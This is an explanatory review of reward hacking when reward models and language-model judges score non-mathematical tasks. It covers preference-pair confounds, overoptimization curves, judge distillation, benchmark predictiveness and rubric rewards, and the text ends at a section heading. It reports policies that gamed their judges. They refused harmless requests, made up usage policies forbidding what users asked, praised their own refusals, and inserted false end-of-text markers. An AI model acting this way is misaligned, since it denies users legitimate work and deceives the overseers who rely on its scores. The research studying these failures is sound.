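# Reward hacking and the choice of preference pairs when reward models judge reasoning outside mathematics

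## Preference pairs, reward models and questions without a checkable answer

A reward model is a learned program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers train large language models to produce responses that earn higher rewards. The reward model itself learns from examples, usually preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that someone preferred. Because the pairs can't cover every case and labellers make mistakes, some bad responses will get too high a reward, and training for higher rewards tends to make the language model produce those responses. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats wordiness, flattery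 of the user and fabricated reasoning as ways of exploiting the gap between the reward and what developers want.

In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a test suite often reveals reward hacking. There is no such check for a legal opinion, a diagnosis or an essay on free will, so a language model can keep gaining reward for a long time before anyone notices that its reasoning has stopped improving. The flaws it can exploit depend heavily on who wrote the responses in the preference pairs, which responses were compared, and who chose the better one.

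### The training loop

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a set of prompts and a language model that can already follow instructions. For each prompt, the developer collects two or more responses from the model, an earlier version of it, other models or people. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads two of the responses and picks one. The developer then fits a reward model to the resulting pairs.

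In the usual setup, the annotator's work ends there. The language model, called the policy, then generates new responses to the prompts. The reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. After enough rounds of this, the reward model may be scoring text unlike anything in the pairs, and the reward can keep rising while quality falls.

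Developers usually restrain the policy with a penalty. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the policy maximises the average reward minus β times a KL divergence:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. A larger β penalizes that movement more heavily.

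Instead of building a dedicated scorer, some developers prompt or fine-tune an ordinary language model, called a judge, to grade or compare responses. When they train a policy on the judge's scores, the judge serves as a reward model, and the policy can exploit it as it can other reward models.

### From comparisons to a score

A label says only that one response beat another. To get from there to a number, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

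P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the labels in the collection become as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

−ln σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

and training minimises the average over all pairs. A model that puts the preferred response 2.2 ahead pays 0.11 on that pair, one that cannot tell the two apart pays 0.69, and one that puts the wrong response 2.2 ahead pays 2.30. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

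The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt to every reward leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, because it cancels in the subtraction. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 5 on one question and 3 on another does not mean that the first answer is better. A high score also does not mean that a response is good in any absolute sense, and a valid pair can consist of two bad answers.

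The labels also omit the reasons for a preference. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, a cautious one that admits uncertainty and a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The annotator prefers the first. Nobody can tell from that label how much the annotator valued caution, how much brevity would have counted if the shorter answer had included the caveat, or which of two longer answers the same person would choose. The reward model has to infer all this from many such labels, and it extrapolates to cases the pairs don't cover.

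### Three kinds of task outside mathematics

The tasks at issue have little in common beyond the lack of a cheap answer key, and the reasons for the lack differ.

In law, medicine and questions about long texts, an answer often exists but takes a lot of time or money to check. A lawyer can find out in a day whether a cited case supports the claim, a later test can confirm a diagnosis, and someone who has read the whole novel can answer a question about its plot. An experimenter with a budget can therefore assemble a gold standard for a sample of such questions, either an answer key or an evaluator more trustworthy than the reward model, and use it to check whether rising reward has brought more right answers.

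No budget is large enough to obtain a checkable answer to a conceptual question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines conceptual questions as those that have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of resolution, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Its main examples are ethics, free will and the nature of consciousness. The same group's announcement of the data, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, adds forecasts of the far future and many questions about AI safety. A question can be difficult without being conceptual. It may take decades to establish whether a given chemical causes cancer, but scientists agree on what would establish it. Many subjects include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. In voting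 theory, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms is inconsistent, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

Matters of taste have no right answer at all, whereas people can misjudge an argument about a conceptual question even when nobody knows the answer. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. A reader who prefers the rhymed one has made no mistake. By contrast, nobody knows whether utilitarianism is the correct moral theory, but an objection about infinite utilities clearly does not apply if the defender has limited the theory to finite cases, so an annotator who rewards that objection has made a mistake.

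The annotator's authority therefore depends on the task. For the goldfish poems, the annotator's verdict more or less defines which poem is better. For the legal question, the verdict can be wrong, and a lawyer can show that it is. For the conceptual question, it can also be wrong, but only further argument could show this, which is why some researchers have experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. A set of preference pairs may well contain all three kinds of task, and the Bradley-Terry loss has no term that distinguishes them.

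### A confound in a hundred pairs

Suppose a developer has 100 preference pairs. In 90 of them, only the preferred response has a polished style, and in the other 10, only the rejected response does. This could happen if experts wrote most of the good answers and also write well. Polish is then a confound, a feature that correlates with the preferred label without making a response better.

Take the simplest possible reward model, one whose only input is style. It gives a polished response a reward of w and an unpolished one a reward of 0. Its average loss is

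−0.9 · ln σ(w) − 0.1 · ln σ(−w)

which is smallest where σ(w) = 0.9, that is, at w = ln(90/10), or about 2.2. On fresh pairs from the same source this model picks the preferred response 90% of the time, a figure many developers would be happy with. On pairs in which both responses are equally polished it has nothing to go on and scores 50%.

A policy trained against this reward model gains 2.2 units of reward by adding polish and nothing by improving an argument. Zhao derives that the best policy under the penalised objective above multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose two responses have the same content and were equally likely at the start, but one is polished and the other plain. With β = 1, the polished one becomes nine times as likely as the plain one, which reproduces the annotators' 90 to 10 split. With β = 0.1, the ratio is nine to the tenth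 power, or about 3.5 billion to one, so the policy almost always produces the polished response rather than the plain one.

If the polished response had been preferred in 50 pairs and rejected in the other 50, the weight on polish would be ln(50/50) = 0, leaving nothing to exploit. This result applies to a model with no other input. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such weights arise in direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to the pairs with the same logistic loss and no separate reward model. The follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), summarises the two channels found in that analysis. Either the irrelevant feature is more common in the preferred responses, as in the 90 pairs, or it is correlated with differences in real quality and gains some of their predictive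 power.

The second channel can operate even when polished and plain responses win equally often. Suppose the polished response wins 50 pairs in which it is better on substance by a margin of 2, and loses the other 50, in which it is worse by a margin of 1. Polish then doesn't predict the winner, but a model that weighs both substance and polish will still learn to penalise polish, with a negative weight that tends towards half the size of its weight for substance. This happens because the pairs with the narrower margin are harder to get right, and the plain response won all of them.

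Adding more pairs from the same source does not help, since both channels are properties of the source, but adding a different kind of pair can. Moya and colleagues use ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the irrelevant feature, and label one response the winner at random. Adding 100 such ties to the first example brings the count to 140 against 60 and lowers the weight from 2.2 to ln(140/60), about 0.85. In one of their experiments, a small Llama model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the right choice, and seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlated with it in the training pairs. In the test, those seven details favored the wrong hotel. With 500 ties drawn at random, the model chose correctly 74.6% of the time. Ties that the model already scores as equal provide no training signal, and using the 500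 ties on which its implicit rewards differed most raised accuracy to 92.1%.

The researchers knew the formula for the hotels' quality, so they could build exact ties. Two essays on free will that are equally good and differ only in style are much harder to find, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties.

Real collections of preference pairs are less lopsided than 90 to 10. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind several open reward models. When only one response had list-like structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. By the formula above, these imbalances correspond to weights of 0.64 and 0.18.

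To test how trained models respond to such features, the researchers had a language model rewrite a response to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in that feature. This is one way to make a matched pair, in which the two responses differ in the quality at issue and in as little else as possible. Preference models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. People mostly liked structure too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. With jargon they disagreed on more than half, although the imbalance in the training data was slight. Counting one feature at a time is evidently a poor guide to how a large network will treat it, perhaps because jargon tends to appear with other features that the count leaves out. Further training on pairs in which the altered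 response was labelled as rejected lowered the average disagreement across five features from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Authorship is a subtler confound than lists or jargon. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested gave rewards that correlated weakly with how typical a text was of particular language models. This correlation explained about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 4 to 16% for individual models. It is generally small, but can be large in a collection where authorship tracks quality. Cooper and colleagues warn that in their data, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a scorer could do well by recognising the writer.

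### What "unbiased" can mean

People who ask for unbiased preference pairs may want any of several things, and a collection can have one without the others.

They may mean that no confound correlates with the label. This is the meaning in the example, and matched pairs and ties are remedies for such confounds.

They may mean coverage, which requires the pairs to include the kinds of response the policy will produce during training. A collection can be free of confounds and still lack coverage. If every response in it runs to two paragraphs, the labels provide no information about a ten-page answer with forty citations, and the reward model's score for such an answer is a guess. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the policy moves further from the reward model's training data as training continues, so the reward model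 must extrapolate rather than interpolate. The choice of rejected responses matters as much as their range. Zhao observes that if all of them are obviously bad, the pairs may teach refusals and formatting but no fine distinctions about truth, and that if the two responses are too alike, the labels become noisy and expensive. One remedy is to use on-policy pairs, in which both responses come from the policy being trained. Off-policy pairs come from other models or from people.

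Or they may mean that the labels track quality. Suppose the annotators of a medical collection cannot verify the answers and tend to choose the more confident one. Even if the developer balances style perfectly and samples every response from the policy, a reward model that learns these labels correctly will reward confidence. Lambert adds that the labels may not express a stable preference. The theorem that lets economists represent a person's preferences by a single number assumes, among other things, that the preferences are complete and transitive. Annotators' preferences drift while they work, depend on how the interface frames the comparison, and can be intransitive when the responses are complex.

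Accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual measure of a reward model, is a poor test for these problems. The held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs and have the same confounds, gaps and annotators. The style-only model still scored 90%. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the developer's goal is a better policy.

### Why developers use learned rewards anyway

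Training with a reward model can go wrong in all these ways, so a developer might prefer to train only on questions with an answer key and hope that better reasoning carries over to other questions. But much of what people ask a language model has no answer key, and people can often compare two answers even when they could write neither. Until recently, it was hard to tell from the evidence whether better reasoning does carry over, because training with an answer key and training with a reward model normally use different prompts as well as different rewards. Any difference in results could come from either.

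Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, several times with one reinforcement learning recipe and 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many fields with reference answers (mostly science and engineering, with some business, economics and history), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with the reference, or from a reward model, which scores the whole response without seeing a reference. Chat requests have no reference answers, so runs on them could use only the reward model. The recipe had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the base model as it was trained to increase the reward.

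They then tested each policy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with known answers, and on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Scores on the last two benchmarks are the percentage of comparisons that the policy wins against an older GPT-4 model.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
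| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to the policy's performance in mathematics, but both mattered on open-ended requests. With mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, presumably because responses to competition problems differ little except in the answer. With questions from many fields, the same change added 12.7 points, and chat prompts raised the score to 61.2.

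More verifiable data did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with the same kind of verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, no better than the small verifier runs. Scores from chat training with the reward model rose from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, though the larger sets also had more training steps. The pattern recurred with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small Llama model. Yin and colleagues conclude that gains on open-ended requests require a reward model and that scores from verifier training plateau far below those from reward-model training.

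The mathematics scores are the more reassuring part of the result. Graded against an answer key, a policy trained only on chat, with just 4.4% of its prompts about mathematics or statistics, came within a point of the policy trained on mathematics with a verifier. A reward model that measured only polish would be unlikely to produce that result. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may partly encode correctness. But almost any reasonable reward might also draw out mathematical ability that the base model already had, in which case the scores are weaker evidence of the reward's quality.

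The open-ended columns are weaker evidence because a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged every comparison. The chat-trained policy wrote longer answers than the verifier runs, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval against about 435, and a careless judge overrates length. However, AlpacaEval's score already corrects for length, and when the researchers discounted both length and formatting on Arena-Hard, the chat-trained policy still led the one trained on mathematics with a verifier by 77.0 to 62.8. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, repeated the comparisons for three of the policies. Their order stayed the same, but on AlpacaEval the chat-trained policy's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and its lead over the verifier runs shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13.

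So the direction of the finding is fairly secure, but its size depends on who is judging. Judges and reward models can also share biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that both favour vague answers more than people do. A policy that learned such a bias from its reward model would win more comparisons with either judge, and Yin and colleagues had no human ratings that could have revealed this.

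## Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge, and the policies trained against them

Few researchers can afford to have people rate a policy's responses at every stage of training, so a strong reward model or judge often serves as the gold standard instead. Researchers use it to label the training data, fit weaker models to those labels, and train policies against the weaker models. They can then score the policies with the strong model as often as they like.

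### Gold reward as a function of distance

The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Their gold standard was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had fitted to human preferences. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and set a tenth of the pairs aside for testing. They then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. This setup has no annotator errors, so any gap between a small model's reward and the gold reward comes from what the small model failed to learn.

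Gao and colleagues raised the small models' reward in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. The picked responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones, and the KL divergence between the two depends only on n:

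KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 samples this is 1.8 nats, for 1,000 it is 5.9, and for 60,000 it is 10.0.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy has a gold reward of zero, two simple curves fit the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and b is the rate at which the gain declines.

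With a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, best-of-16 sampling (d = 1.35) gives a gold reward of 0.90. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 148 samples per prompt. Beyond that point, drawing more samples lowers the gold reward of the chosen response. It falls to 0.66 with 60,000 samples and to zero at d = 4, where the chosen response is on average no better than one taken at random. Nobody would draw the 24 million samples that d = 4 requires, but reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can move it much further from where it began.

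The curve for reinforcement learning also has a peak, where ln d = a/b − 1. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both in improving the responses and in making them worse. The same number of nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also fit the results for 60,000.

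Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to poor coverage, because optimisation leads to responses unlike those in the training pairs. Random error in the reward can't account for the decline. If the small model's reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting for high reward would always raise the gold reward, though by less than the small model's reward. If the gold reward and the noise had equal variance, the gold reward would rise by half as much as the small model's reward.

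Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward started to fall later. More preference pairs also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study gives no explicit law for the number of pairs. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given distance and had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the gain from collecting fresh labels during training, but they did not test the estimate. Covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add b·d·ln k to the gold reward, provided that a and b stay constant and the distances add up.

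They had also guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how many pairs they were trained on. The results weakly supported this. If it were true in general, developers could choose a reward model by its performance on a fixed set of pairs, without training any policies.

The decline also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods.

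Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a gold model can itself be wrong about what people want, and that their curves don't measure this error. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once policies could.

### A large judge and its imitators

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with language-model judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took prompts and responses from the public preference data for Tulu 3, a family of open models, and kept only responses written by a mixed pool of models. The gold standard scored each response from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. In most of the experiments, the judges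 therefore learned from scores for single responses rather than from preference pairs.

The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. Reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters because of the cost, learned to write out their reasoning first. They first imitated the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written for each score, a step called distillation. They were then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − e²/81, where e is the difference between the judge's score and the gold standard's. This second step mostly fixed malformed output, which fell from 5–10% of judgments to under 1%.

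Liu and colleagues then trained three policies against these judges: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses, and training made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, normally without a KL penalty, and gpt-oss-120b periodically scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. Because preliminary runs had produced responses crafted to attract high scores, the researchers added a rule to the judging prompt to treat any response with such content as very poor.

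### Judges that score without reasoning

With non-reasoning judges, the results followed the pattern that Gao and colleagues had described. Most policies received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but all of them showed severe reward hacking by the end of training when gpt-oss-120b scored them. Larger judges delayed the decline in gpt-oss-120b's scores and allowed a higher peak, though even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline.

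Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with that judge. The first was a KL penalty, but the policy was hacking the judge by the end of training at all four strengths they tried. The second was to have gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for every prompt, since researchers in medicine and science have based rewards on such rubrics. The judge received the rubric both during its own training and when it scored the policy's outputs. Its scores came closer to the gold standard's, but the policies still learned to exploit it.

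### Judges that reason first

The policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also earned nearly the maximum score from their judges, but this time their scores from the gold standard rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. These scores alone would suggest that reasoning judges solve the problem of reward hacking.

The responses were evidence against that conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had largely stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, marked its response as finished, and then added its own assessment praising the refusal. It also made up a usage policy that banned exactly what the user wanted. The researchers inspected 100 responses by hand and saw this strategy throughout.

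In the one judgment that Liu and colleagues print in full, the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, treats the invented policy as genuine and concludes that the refusal was correct. They reworded the judging prompt several times, even adding rules against this trick, without success. The judge's input contained nothing to counter the policy model's praise of itself. Some researchers try to address this with a critic trained to argue against the response.

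On the second version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy scored 89.6% on the 250 creative writing requests, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's 500 harder requests, which are mainly in software engineering and mathematics, and the policies trained from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level. Even so, a model with 8 billion parameters had matched the creative writing scores of some of the best models of 2025, largely by refusing to write. Such win rates, which Yin and colleagues also used, are hard to interpret without reading a sample of the responses.

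### Similar agreement, different outcomes

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 held-out responses. An alpha of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies as scored by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
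| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled from short reasoning | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled from medium reasoning | 86.0 | Less reward hacking, moderate scores |
| 4B, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | No decline |
| 8B, distilled from long reasoning | 89.3 | No decline |

A developer choosing by agreement would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, but the policies trained against it collapsed. The plain 14-billion-parameter judge, with agreement of 87.8, failed too, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, at 85.9, did not show the usual decline. Three of the judges scored within a tenth of a point of one another, at about 86, but had three different outcomes. This is evidence against Gao and colleagues' guess that equal performance on held-out data means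 equal robustness, although their guess was about the loss of ordinary reward models, not the agreement of judges.

Policies exploited the reasoning judges that skipped distillation much as they exploited the non-reasoning judges, so reasoning alone did not make the difference. Training against an unmodified Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge brought only small gains under the gold standard. Among the distilled judges, the amount of reasoning mattered; the three levels averaged 43, 200 and 982 reasoning tokens per judgment. Judge size mattered too, since gold-standard scores still fell with a distilled judge of 1.7 billion parameters, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of that size.

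Liu and colleagues take this to mean that a judge needs detailed supervision of how it reaches its scores, not just the scores. Less encouragingly, a judge that closely copies the gold standard's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, in which case a policy that learns to deceive the copy will also deceive the original. Copying can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and fell for the same responses. Either way, "no decline" in the table means only that gpt-oss-120b's scores did not fall. The 4-billion-parameter judge still failed as badly as the others for the user who wanted an essay and got a refusal.

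One experiment used a pairwise judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that chose the better of two responses. A response's reward was the share of the other seven in its group that it beat. The non-reasoning version of the judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of held-out pairs, and the policy trained against it showed severe reward hacking. The reasoning version agreed on 94.8%. The policy trained against it scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing requests and 86.2% on the harder ones, within two points of o3 on both.

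The policy again earned its scores through deception. It inserted false end-of-text markers, praised its own work, and added requirements to the task that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these added requirements as the user's, which counted against the competing response. Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with single scores, so Liu and colleagues did not extend the experiment to other models.

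A test on fixed responses could easily miss such flaws. Suppose a judge gives full marks to some kind of bad response that the policy initially writes once in every 1,000 attempts. Even if all 738 test responses came from that policy, they would include fewer than one example on average, and the measured agreement would hardly change. But each policy wrote more than a million responses in 1,200 steps, so it would have produced this kind of response over 1,000 times even if training had not made it more common, and each reward makes the next occurrence more likely. In a controlled study with mathematics problems, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first from how often the policy already produced such responses and how often the judge accepted them, but not from the judge's overall accuracy.

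### What accuracy on a benchmark predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by comparing the candidates' accuracy on public benchmarks, because training a policy with each one takes far more compute. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the name "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it produces. Several benchmark papers present evidence that the gap is small for their own benchmark.

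Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, went furthest in checking reward models against the judgments of real users. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 pairs with human votes, along with questions that have checkable answers. To test its scores, they had nine well-known reward models choose preferred responses from the same pool, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had generated by writing 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Llama on each resulting set of pairs by direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies. Four of the nine ranked slightly below the original Llama model.

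Accuracy on the human-preference pairs was the best single predictor of the votes, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for the benchmark. Scores on RewardBench, the older standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompt was more informative than its average, which makes sense if a policy gains most where the reward model is weakest. But with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95, and this was the best of many measures the researchers tried.

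*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 18,000 pairs that covers 49 kinds of request, with labels based on GPT-4's scores. Some of its items are harder than pairs because the reward model must rank one good response above each of several worse ones. Zhou and colleagues also used reward models for best-of-5 sampling and scored the chosen responses on other benchmarks. *RMB*'s ranking of the reward models correlated positively with these results, more strongly for the harder items than for the pairs, while RewardBench's ranking again matched the results poorly.

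In both studies, the reward models chose only among responses from an untrained policy. Frick and colleagues generated all the responses before training started, and they acknowledge that a reward model might need different properties for reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning because it is slow and unstable. By the formula above, best-of-5 sampling moves the distribution of responses by only 0.8 nats. A flaw that appears in one response in 1,000 would turn up in 0.5% of groups of five and 1.6% of groups of 16. A reward model could have several such flaws and still score very well on these tests.

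Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested whether their benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in best-of-16 sampling and in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Low scores identified the worst of these reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some with top scores did not improve the policy at all.

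The reward models that failed in this way were usually built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different prompts than the policy was. Malik and colleagues found the same contrast between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with other benchmarks, and they call high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the model itself. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) doubts that general benchmarks are very informative about reward models built for one application, because what counts as a good response there depends on the organisation's own rules.

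The 17 reward models of Malik and colleagues mostly led to policies of similar quality or to no improvement. In other experiments, policies collapsed. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The same 8-billion-parameter policy was trained against each judge under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but with RRM-32B its average on those tests dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which reward models of similar accuracy also led to very different policies.

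A reward model's accuracy is more informative when it is measured on prompts like those used to train the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set predicted which reward model would help much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. It also found that RewardBench 2 accuracy correlated negatively with the policies' improvement.

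The responses can also come from the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics against judges that could not see the correct answers, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. Before training, Wang measured how likely each judge was to score one of the policy's right answers above one of its wrong ones. Judges that were better at this tended to accept fewer additional wrong answers during training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

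This measure predicted how badly a judge would fail, but no judge was safe. The best one, with 7 billion parameters, ranked the two answers correctly about 88% of the time and still accepted roughly half of the policies' wrong answers late in training. A judge with 1 billion parameters ranked them correctly 76% of the time and ended up accepting 99% of the wrong answers. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points on average in any of the 12 combinations, and it fell under the weaker judges.

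Wang could run this test easily because every problem had a known answer. To run it on essays or diagnoses, a developer would first need trustworthy labels for a sample of the policy's responses. gpt-oss-120b would have been a poor source of those labels because it gave high marks to unwarranted refusals.

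## Rubric scores as the reward in medicine and science

Checking whether a medical answer mentions a particular drug interaction is much easier than judging which of two long answers is better. Many developers therefore write a rubric for each prompt and reward the policy for every criterion its response meets. Rubrics did not prevent reward hacking with the non-reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but those judges still gave a single overall score. In medicine and science, the criteria usually determine the reward directly.

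### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something a good response contains and negative for a fault. A language model, called the verifier, reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not met. Unlike a verifier that compares a final answer with a key, it has to interpret text, and it can be wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

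reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

which always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The rubric gives 5 points for warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 3 for suggesting paracetamol instead, 2 for listing at least three signs of bleeding, and 2 for advising the patient to talk to a doctor or pharmacist. A short answer that gives the warning and suggests paracetamol earns 8 of the 12 points, a reward of 0.67. A longer answer meets all four criteria but wrongly adds that aspirin is a safe substitute. Aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding, but no criterion covers it, so the longer answer earns a reward of 1 even though the verifier has marked every criterion correctly.

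Adding a negative criterion that penalizes recommending another drug that causes bleeding helps only if its weight is large enough. With a weight of −2, the longer answer still wins, scoring 12/14 (0.86) against 10/14 (0.71) for the short one. At −4 they tie, and at −6 the short answer wins by 0.78 to 0.67. But the rubric's author has to foresee the mistake about aspirin, and the next response may contain a different one.

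A rubric score, unlike a preference label, comes with the criteria used to produce it, so researchers can trace a bad reward to a particular criterion or to a missing one.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

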